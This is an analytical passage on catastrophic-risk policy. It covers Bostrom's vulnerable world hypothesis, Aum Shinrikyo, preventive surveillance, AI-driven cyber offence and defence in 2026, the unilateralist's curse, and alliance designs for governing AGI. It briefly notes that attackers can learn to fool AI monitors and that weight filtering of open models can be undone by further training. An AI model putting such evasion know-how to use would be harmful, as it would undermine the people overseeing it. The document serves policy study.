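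The formula also treats holders as independent individuals drawn at random. But a holder may be a company, where colleagues may refuse a mad order. If a company employs thousands of people who could each misuse the capability alone, N should count them all. Bostrom notes that during the Cold War more American officers were physically able to launch nuclear weapons than were authorised to. Holders are also not independent if one attack inspires others.

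The risk also grows over time. If one holder in a million becomes destructive each year, the chance that at least one of ten thousand holders does so is 1% in the first year and 18% over twenty years.

Bostrom doubts that making people less destructive would help much. Nobody knows how many people who want destruction it would take for a future technology to cause catastrophe, so he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of such people reduces it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the plausible range covers three to six orders, this removes 5 to 10% of the risk, which matches his estimate.

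The result is quite different when one destroyer is enough and there are few holders. With ten thousand holders, halving d halves the risk, from 1% to 0.5%, whereas with a million it lowers the risk from 63% to 39%. Bostrom thinks that if only specialists in certain laboratories can use a dangerous technology at first, screening them could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the missing skill

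Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came close to Bostrom's description. It began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it on. The last change seems to have followed a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election. On 20 March 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured.

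The cult had also tried to make biological weapons, but failed. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the programme with help from leading members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had millions of dollars, its own production sites, a programme head who had done doctoral studies in virology, and a medical doctor among its senior members. The cult released large amounts of material several times, apparently without harming anyone. It most likely never had a potent agent, and Bleek thinks other obstacles would probably have defeated it if it had.

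Aum's members lacked practical experience, and they were careless and impatient with technical problems. Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria in a laboratory takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Bleek takes only limited comfort from these failings, because a future group may be less inept and because Aum kept trying for years after its first failures. The police missed a chance to stop it. In 1993 they took samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

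The case gives a rough check on d. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, in a country of some 125 million people, which is roughly one in ten million. Counting all 10,000 members would give one in 12,500, but most of them apparently did not know what they were working on. The lower figure leaves out anyone in Japan who had similar wishes but no such group to join. It may be too high in another respect, because Asahara's followers expected to survive the apocalypse and may not have been willing to die for it.

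In other cases, the people involved have usually lacked at least one of skill, access and the desire for mass death. Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and obtained neither. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but no evidence has emerged that he had any. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, who had skill and access but apparently did not want mass death.

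The historical record is therefore weak evidence about motive alone, because an attack needs motive, skill and access together. Suppose that one person in a million has the motive, one in a thousand the skill and one in a hundred the access, and that the three are independent. Among eight billion people, 8,000 have the motive, eight of those also have the skill, and the expected number with all three is 0.08. If an obedient AI supplied the skill to everyone, the expected number would be 80. These rates are invented, but they show how a world could go for decades without a catastrophic attack and then quickly become dangerous with no change in human nature.

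Whether better AI makes mass destruction more likely depends largely on whether the main obstacle has been a lack of motive or a lack of skill. If few people want mass destruction, better AI changes little. Aum Shinrikyo suggests that skill was the obstacle at least once, since the cult had the motive, money and persistence. An AI that runs a laboratory could replace practice at the bench, but one that only gives advice may not.

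### Limiting access and policing in advance

One response is to keep the capability, or something it requires, away from most people. This has worked fairly well for real nuclear weapons, but it would fail for Bostrom's easy nukes because glass and batteries are everywhere. For biology, he suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own DNA synthesis machines, and having laboratories check their staff's backgrounds.

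Advanced AI is currently easier to restrict than glass but harder to restrict than uranium. It requires many specialised chips, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over who uses them.

Deterrence adds little against people who want destruction, even if the police are certain to catch them afterwards. Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing, stopping plotters before they act. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they come in and sends suspicious ones to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

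Policing would have to be extraordinarily reliable if everyone could hold the technology. If there are a million holders and on average one in a million wants destruction, a police force that stops 99% of plots reduces the risk that at least one succeeds from 63% to 1%. With eight billion holders, about 8,000 would want destruction, and the police could miss no more than one plot in 800,000 to keep the risk at 1%. Limiting access makes policing far easier, so the two measures work better together than alone.

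False alarms would also be a problem. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag eight million people, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require the system to flag no more than one innocent person in ten thousand.

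Policing within states also does not cover states that refuse to take part. If one misuse could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without the necessary controls would endanger all the others. So Bostrom argues that some vulnerabilities would also require global governance strong enough to compel states, either through institutions or through one dominant superpower.

He considers this before anyone has found a black ball because a surveillance system of this kind would take many years to build, while there might be only hours or days of warning. He suggests that states could build it early and leave it mostly unused, although a tyrant could still take over a standby system. He mentions designs in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can see the data, but concedes that it is unclear how well they would work. He concludes that the hypothesis is one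 reason in favour of building the system, but not that states should build it.

### When more effort helps the defender

Neither measure stops everyone, so safety also depends on whether defenders can withstand the attacks that remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which extra investment by both attackers and defenders first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

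For example, a wall along half a border does little good, because an attacker can go round it. Doubling its length closes the gap and makes it much more than twice as useful. In 1940 Germany invaded France around the end of the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that if both countries had spent twice as much, the defence would plausibly have done notably better.

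Their software model makes the pattern exact. A program has K flaws, and both sides search for them. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. A flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses is a "zero day", which the attacker can exploit. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, neither above K, the expected number of zero days is

A × (K − D) / K

The attacker finds A flaws, and each has a (K − D)/K chance of having escaped the defender. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

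| Effort on each side | Expected zero days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort by both attackers and defenders, so they make matters worse up to 50 on this scale and better after that. Nobody knows where real software falls on it.

The table is less reassuring when an attacker needs only one flaw. If the defender's effort is 90 and the attacker's is 10, the attacker can still expect to find one zero day. A defender may accept that result against a thief, but it could be fatal against an attacker who wants destruction. The benefit to the defender becomes decisive only when hardly any flaws are left.

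In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if they used similar AI tools. New code makes defence harder because it adds flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated searching could help either side in the short run, and would decisively favour defence if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than programmers created new ones.

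*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that more investment always helps the defender in the end. Its model compares how much one more unit of AI helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender. The defender may start with the advantage, but part of the attacker's effect comes from eroding the defender's AI, and this part grows as the defender relies on AI more. That advantage can therefore shrink as the defender spends. The two models differ mainly in whether extra defence just removes flaws for good, as a patch does, or also gives the attacker something to undermine. An AI monitor that an attacker can learn to fool seems closer to the second case.

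Scaling up does not help defenders in every field either. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that missile defence probably does not follow their pattern, while defence against drone swarms may. Other researchers worry most about biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one, so a defender with better AI could still lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

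Bostrom argues that people should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first, an approach he calls differential technological development. He acknowledges that this does not solve cases in which destruction stays permanently easier than protection. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products cause, including harm from any open models they release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that defensive tools may help attackers, since either side can use software that finds flaws.

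### Attack and defence in 2026

Computer security is the best current test, because attackers and defenders both use advanced AI there. In April 2026 British ministers wrote to businesses after officials tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found it "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than earlier systems. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* quoted the UK's AI Security Institute's estimate that such capabilities were doubling about every four months, compared with every eight months before. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected defenders because others might use it for attacks, a concern reported in iPress' *Британія попереджає про нову еру кібератак на тлі розвитку штучного інтелекту*.

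Such a restriction gives defenders a head start until a comparable model becomes freely available. The head start would last between three and ten months at the current lag of open-weight models. That is long enough to patch a browser, but not to replace a power grid's control systems.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tried to make its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before releasing it. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and exercises while keeping general programming skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions.

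The precautions doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still do four-fifths of the test and outperformed its predecessor. Someone who downloads the weights can also train the model further on the missing material, so this kind of filtering mostly delays capable attackers rather than stopping them. In the same month, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that find flaws.

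On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a noticeable rise since September in attacks that used autonomous AI tools. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were finding old weaknesses much faster, not exploiting new ones. They sometimes found within minutes a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Basic security practices still worked. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* added that attackers ran their software on cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. The illegal resale shows that keeping a model on the company's own computers does not keep it from everyone who should not have it.

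The FBI issued a similar warning about intrusions in which AI tools automated much of the work, with limited human involvement. These campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. American officials increasingly suspected China-linked hackers of several recent breaches of government systems. China rejected the accusation.

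Defenders have gained from AI too. In a British pilot project, AI found hundreds of potential flaws in government code, and the NCSC is building a national system of automated defence over five years. But techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports a widening gap between organisations that use AI to protect themselves and those with weak security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) had warned that organisations slow to adopt new defences would face attackers with AI while their own staff had none. In the software model, A rises for every organisation, but D rises only for those that adopt the new defences.

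*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) suggests that when attacks are this cheap, defenders should put all their extra money into faster repair. That was the best plan at the lowest attack cost in its model, where the defender invests first and the attacker responds. Compared with a plan that could improve only the discovery of problems, it cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Attackers stopped attacking entirely only when an attack cost nearly five times as much.

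This advice is sensible against thieves and spies, who do more damage the longer they stay inside a system. It helps much less against someone who wants to cause destruction, needs to succeed only once, and would not give up just because an attack had become expensive.

None of the attackers in the British and American warnings appears to want the end of civilisation, so the events of 2026 provide almost no evidence about d. They do show that once a capability becomes cheap, people who already have a motive can use it within months.

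### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson doubts the trend behind such warnings. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he wrote that he had yet to see a data series in which small groups did more damage over time with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computers. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had compared the lethality of weapons through history, found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. The most destructive weapons need large support teams.

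Kelly's claim is probably too strong. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately crashed it, killing 149 other people, more than a lone attacker with a sword could have. But an arsonist in a crowded wooden city might have matched him, and Hanson is right that nobody has shown a steady rise in how many people one attacker can kill.

British figures on cyberattacks do not supply the missing series either. The NCSC counted 89 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*. It counted 80 in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The agency may have changed how it counts, and many of these attacks came from states and organised criminals rather than small groups.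 The latest year also ended just before the rise that the agency reported in November. Even so, extrapolating from the first two counts would have greatly overestimated the third.

The lack of a worsening trend is weaker evidence against a black ball than against a gradual worsening. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of explosives up to 1944. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and spoke as an expert in explosives, was sure the bomb would never go off. But if no period without disaster, however long, counts against the black-ball hypothesis, it is hard to say what would, and the case for burdensome precautions has to rest on judgements about specific technologies.

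Hanson also objects to the remedy. He fears that very unlikely but extreme scenarios are a poor guide to policy, because for every one that calls for more government, someone could construct another that calls for less. Bostrom discusses the first kind at length but says almost nothing about the second, on the grounds that the drawbacks of government are already well known. Hanson thinks that novel drawbacks deserve the same imaginative effort. He adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy response to fears about nanotechnology. He does not oppose stronger institutions as such, but he would prefer to make government better at its job, so that people can have the benefits without the drawbacks.

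The Aum case supports his view to some extent. The Japanese police had samples from the cult's building and a series of disappearances and murders to investigate, so they did not need cameras around everyone's neck to stop it. Good ordinary policing might have been enough for a group of that size, which operated for years and made mistakes in public. It might not be enough for one person with a very capable AI, who would leave fewer traces and need no followers.

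### Reducing the number of destroyers

Both Bostrom and his critics mostly treat the apocalyptic residual as a fact about human nature. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that its membership changes, so researchers should study who belongs to it and why. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant part of it. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

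If he is right, surveillance could partly defeat its own purpose, because a state that watches everyone may drive more people to hate the world. In the formula, a system that stops half of all plots but doubles the number of plotters leaves the risk unchanged. Ćirković therefore recommends work on deradicalisation and on limiting the spread of totalitarian movements. He also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can steer away from dangerous ones before anybody builds them. Parts of this map would have to be secret, since a list of black balls would also be useful to a destroyer.

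His evidence for the effect is thin, consisting mainly of the novel and scholarship on how totalitarian movements glorify death. He does not tally what led actual would-be destroyers to want destruction. Aum developed in a democracy, and its early members were looking for a sense of purpose. Life inside the cult was closer to his description. Asahara had defectors killed, and each crime made it harder for his inner circle to leave. A useful study would compare such groups with the many apocalyptic sects that never hurt anyone.

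The value of such a programme, like that of policing, depends on how far the capability has already spread. Among a few thousand holders, a successful programme could remove a large part of the risk without putting anyone under surveillance. But it would not bring d to zero, and among billions of holders even a small remainder would be enough to cause destruction.

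## Alliances among holders who share a vision

Screening, policing and defence all work better when few actors hold a dangerous capability. Holders with similar aims can merge their efforts to keep the number small without attacking anyone. Each then gives up some control over the technology, so an alliance makes sense only if its members gain something they could not get separately.

### What allies gain by pooling

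The most direct gain from merging is a longer lead. If the second project is seven weeks behind the first and the third is three months behind the first, the first can pause for only seven weeks before the second catches up. If the first two merge, they can pause for three months, or longer if their combined chips speed them up.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, wants governments to use such a lead mainly for caution. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable once AI is rapidly improving itself. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts.

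An alliance also has fewer adversaries. In the Lag-Attack-Defense example, if five of a leader's ten rivals join it, its chance of beating all its remaining rivals rises from 0.43 to 0.66. The five that joined also have less to fear while the alliance lasts.

Allies can also jointly control a supply chain that no single country controls. The United States leads in AI, but it depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print advanced chips and on Taiwan's TSMC to make the chips. An alliance that includes the main suppliers can put its own orders first and refuse to sell to others. LawAI, a legal research institute, bases its "Chips for Peace" proposal on this power. The proposal compares control over chips and data centres with control over highly enriched uranium, which underpins the international regulation of atomic energy.

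Pooling also has drawbacks. Forethought expects a joint project to be more bureaucratic than a national one, so it could fall behind or make dangerous mistakes. More partners also make secrets harder to keep. If each of nine governments had a 2% chance per year of letting a spy copy the model, the chance of at least one theft would be 17% per year.

### Goods that no member would fund alone

Allies may also be able to pay for things that all of them want a little and none wants enough to buy alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies this idea to people who control vast resources after a rapid advance in AI. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Suppose each person's utility is

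u = x + m × y

where x is what the person spends on their own aims, y is what everyone together spends on the shared good, and m is how much the person values a dollar of the shared good compared with a dollar of their own aims. Someone who moves a dollar to the shared good alone loses 1 and gains only m. If N people each agree to move a dollar, each of them loses 1 and gains N × m. The agreement pays when N × m is at least 1, or

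N ≥ 1/m

Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilisations that everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times more than a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, so m is 0.001 and each person gains from cooperating if more than a thousand take part. If all million cooperate, each gets a value of 1,000 instead of 1.

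Each of them would do even better by cheating. Someone who keeps a galaxy for simulations while the others contribute gets about 1,001. Governments usually solve this problem by taxing everyone, and Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts could replace them. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs gives nobody a reason to hold out, but a single refusal voids it. If each of a thousand people has a 99.9% chance of signing, there is only a 37% chance that all of them sign. A contract that needs only 90% of them can survive some refusals, but people can then hope again that others will contribute in their place.

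Adding people to a group does not always increase cooperation on the most widely shared good, because some may prefer a deal within a smaller group. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives an example in which each person values copies of themselves at 1, their nation's glory at 0.8, and "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, at 0.11. Ten people, each from a different nation, will agree to fund hedonium. Forethought says that twenty people, two from each nation, will instead split into pairs and fund national glory.

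| Who cooperates | What they fund | Value to each |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Copies of themselves | 1 |
| Ten people from ten nations | Hedonium | 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 |
| Two people from one nation | National glory | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| All twenty | Hedonium | 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 |

The bottom row shows a gap in the example. All twenty would be better off funding hedonium together than splitting into pairs, so they will split only if they cannot enforce a deal. A pair that defects while the other eighteen keep funding hedonium gets 1.6 + 18 × 0.11, or about 3.6.

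The option of pairing up also makes a partial agreement harder to reach, because it takes ten cooperators to make cooperating better than acting alone, but fifteen to make it better than pairing up. A larger faction can prefer to split off even when everyone keeps their promises. In another of Forethought's examples, nationalists who value their nation's benefit a hundred times more than the universal good would rather cooperate with one billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

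The same formula is discouraging for an alliance of governments, because N is small. Nine members who pay equal shares can fund only goods that each values at least a ninth as much as its own aims. Forethought guesses that this ratio, m, lies between one in a million and one, with each order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, nine contributors would be enough to fund the shared good about 16% of the time, and a thousand would be enough half the time.

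If the members pay unequal shares, the deal is worthwhile for each member whose m is at least its share of the cost. A government that pays 52% has to care about the shared good at least 52% as much as it cares about its own aims, while one that pays 2% needs to care only 2% as much. The member that pays the most therefore needs the strongest commitment to the vision, or some other reward for taking part.

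States in an alliance usually have no common authority that can tax them, but they can reserve some benefits, such as chips and access to AI models, for members who contribute. This works less well on a member rich enough to provide for itself. Malthouse et al. (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, point out that people often have a third option besides contributing and free-riding, which is to buy a private solution. For example, a government that can build its own missile shield may become less interested in helping to fund a shared one.

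Forethought is unsure how far its results generalise. They are clearest when people never tire of getting more of either kind of good, but in the other cases it checked, cooperation never reduced spending on shared causes. If people give a fixed fraction of their income to shared causes, as many seem to do today, cooperation doesn't increase that funding. Cooperation also helps only if the shared goal is worth having, and a large coalition could equally agree to punish wrongdoers excessively.

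### The unilateralist's curse

Allies with identical aims can still harm one another, because they may disagree about the facts. Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. If nineteen decide it is too risky but one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead, the most optimistic country has in effect decided for all of them.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N agents sees V plus a random error. Everyone wants the common good and acts if their own estimate is above zero. If V is negative and each agent independently has a probability p of mistaking it for positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is

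1 − (1 − p)^N

This has the same form as the chance of at least one destroyer among N holders, but here nobody wants any harm. With p at 5%, the risk grows quickly:

| Allies able to act alone | Chance that at least one wrongly acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 9 | 37% |
| 20 | 64% |

The error rate depends on how bad the action is. If the harm is as large as the typical error in judging it (one standard deviation), each agent has a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one, and with four agents the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. Plainly disastrous actions are less likely to be taken by mistake, since hardly anyone would think them good. The unilateralist's curse is most dangerous for actions that are moderately harmful and hard to judge.

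In real cases, it is often unclear whether acting alone was a mistake. Four governments were thought to know how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret, until the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the design together and published it to challenge nuclear secrecy. The landowner Thomas Austin made a clearer mistake in 1859 when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, which many others could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

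The curse also works in reverse when any member can block an action that needs everyone's consent. If each of five allies has an independent 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a good plan, the plan fails 23% of the time. Requiring unanimity therefore makes it less likely that one member acts wrongly alone, but more likely that a good plan is blocked. The United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members each have a veto, is an example, though many vetoes reflect national interests more than honest mistakes about the common good.

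Bostrom and his co-authors propose three kinds of remedy. One is for allies to share and discuss their evidence, which may bring their estimates closer. This takes time, and it can be dangerous if the dispute is about whether to reveal something.

An ally can also discount its own judgement without talking to anyone. If it is the only one in favour of an action, that is evidence that it has overestimated the action's value, much as the winner of an auction has probably bid too much. In one version of the model, good and bad actions are equally likely, and the agents' errors are typically as large as the real differences in value. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations. With four, the threshold rises to 1.

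The third remedy is for each member to defer to the group when acting, whatever they privately think. The group could follow existing law, hold a vote, or let one arbitrarily chosen member, such as the tallest, decide. Letting one member decide brings the risk back down to 5%. A majority vote among five allies lowers it to about 0.1% if their errors are independent, because at least three of them must err for the group to wrongly approve an action.

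Independence is a strong assumption, because allies who share intelligence reports and ask the same AI for advice will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, either all of them are wrong or none are, so the chance of a mistake is 5% with or without a vote. An alliance that wants to catch errors by voting should therefore keep some of its sources and advisers separate.

Some critics think the danger is overstated. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people often treat the curse as a flaw in any group whose members can act alone, even though members who know they are fallible will already be cautious. This caution is close to the second remedy, and it works for governments only if they know how many others could act and treat the others' restraint as evidence, which a confident leader may refuse to do.

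*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further. It relies on a concession by Bostrom and his co-authors that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak.

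The reply is that past societies were often too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. People may also remember the successes better. Neither side has counted cases, so history is weak evidence either way. For allies with a transformative capability, how bad the worst mistake could be matters more than how well mavericks have done on average. A badly judged attack on a rival's AI project could start a war, which would do far more damage than a leaked document.

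### A coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible design for an alliance whose AGI project could come to govern the world. Whoever runs the first project to build AGI decides what the AI should obey. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the project's governing board could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the project's internal rules would then matter as much as a constitution. Forethought presents the design as tentative and claims only that the chance of such an outcome makes each feature more desirable.

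Governments should lead the project, because companies' rules were never meant to control political power. An AI built by a company would probably obey its chief executive or its board, and the chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders. Forethought also expects a government to take over a successful private project, hastily and without consulting its allies.

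An alliance should include several governments so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian, and so that more people have a stake in the result. Forethought would limit it to democracies, partly because the United States would probably refuse to hand power to a global body and might proceed alone if others insisted on one. Another reason is that authoritarian rule has less support in the countries most likely to join. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% among the likely members.

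Forethought's most disputable reason is that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from there to all eight billion adds only one or two. Counting this way is reasonable if the aim is to include a variety of moral views, but it is a poor measure of fairness because it treats adding more than seven billion people as a small step.

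The arrangement should also be temporary, with a binding promise to renegotiate. Nobody knows how to design a good world government, and people may do better after more thought and with AI's help. Each country's share of the votes should be fixed so that no country can seize control by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Shares should differ between countries, because under one vote per country about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed shares can become very unfair if populations later change.

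Outsiders should get large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

The companion proposal on an international project suggests nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what the AI should obey and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

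The founders' rule is the main check on the United States. The other eight founders would together own 15% of the shares, countries in good standing would get 10%, and new members could buy the remaining 23%. Only governments could vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were left out of the vote total, the United States would hold at least 52 of 77 votes. That is just over two-thirds, so the only remaining check would be that it had to persuade five other founders.

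Forethought also wants physical safeguards, mainly in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half the data centres would be outside the country, and leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it.

The unilateralist's curse affects the two safeguards very differently. If each of the nine founders independently errs 5% of the time, the chance that six wrongly agree to unlock the model is about one in a million. If any founder could use a kill switch alone, the chance that at least one did so by mistake would be 37%. That risk may be acceptable if a shutdown delays work by a few days, but not if it lets a rival take the lead.

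### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought took much of this design from Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a network alone, but it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered the globe by 1969.

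The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, which reflected its share of international telephone traffic. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

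New terms took effect in 1973, as promised in the interim agreements. They capped the American share of votes at 40%, moved management away from the American company that had run the system, and made it easier for members to set up regional networks.

This is evidence that a dominant country will share control of a valuable technology and later give some of it up, but the circumstances were favourable. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up influence it would probably have lost anyway in return for speed and control at the start. A country whose AI lead was growing would have much less reason to honour a promise to renegotiate. Satellites also could not enable the United States to ignore the other members, and Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

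It also helps that the United States needs its allies' chip industries more than it needed their satellite technology, which gives them something to bargain with from the start. But AI's military uses are a bigger obstacle than those of satellites were. American export rules kept Intelsat from getting some technical information about military satellites, and far more of what an AGI project learned would be useful in war.

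### Amodei's entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a looser alliance, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build more powerful AI quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

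Like Forethought, Amodei relies on the supply chain and on rewards for outsiders. His entente differs mainly in having no joint project or common vote. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. This makes the alliance easier to join and avoids putting one board in charge of the most powerful AI. But any member with the capability can also act alone, so the unilateralist's curse fully applies.

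The strategy has so far succeeded more at denying technology to rivals than at forming a coalition. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Amodei credits these controls with much of the American lead. But in June 2026 he was still urging democracies to form the coalition and allied governments to consider similar controls. Further American export bills were pending at the time. Anthropic still supports strict controls as company policy.

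The lead over China is much smaller than the one Amodei's argument depends on. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Recent estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind. That gap may matter a great deal if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, but it does not yet give the military superiority he described in 2024.

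The new essay also proposes more obligations for members, who would defend one another, coordinate safety rules and reject AI-powered repression at home. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal as a plan for like-minded democracies to wall themselves off from autocracies.

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the original proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West races to build AGI, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He called this a suicide race because he expected AGI to arrive before anyone could control it, so both sides would lose no matter who finished first. He would rather each country set strict national safety standards and build only AI that people can control.

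Amodei and Tegmark disagree mainly about whether developers will solve alignment in time. If they do, an entente could give its members what Amodei promises, provided its rivals do not attack first. Without alignment, the AI would not carry out the members' shared vision.

### Whether a shared vision is enough

Vague aims make an alliance easier to form but harder to run. The joint project in Forethought's proposal would aim to develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity" and prevent destructive uses. Hardly any government would object to that, but the members could still disagree about which uses are destructive and what the AI should do when their citizens' values conflict.

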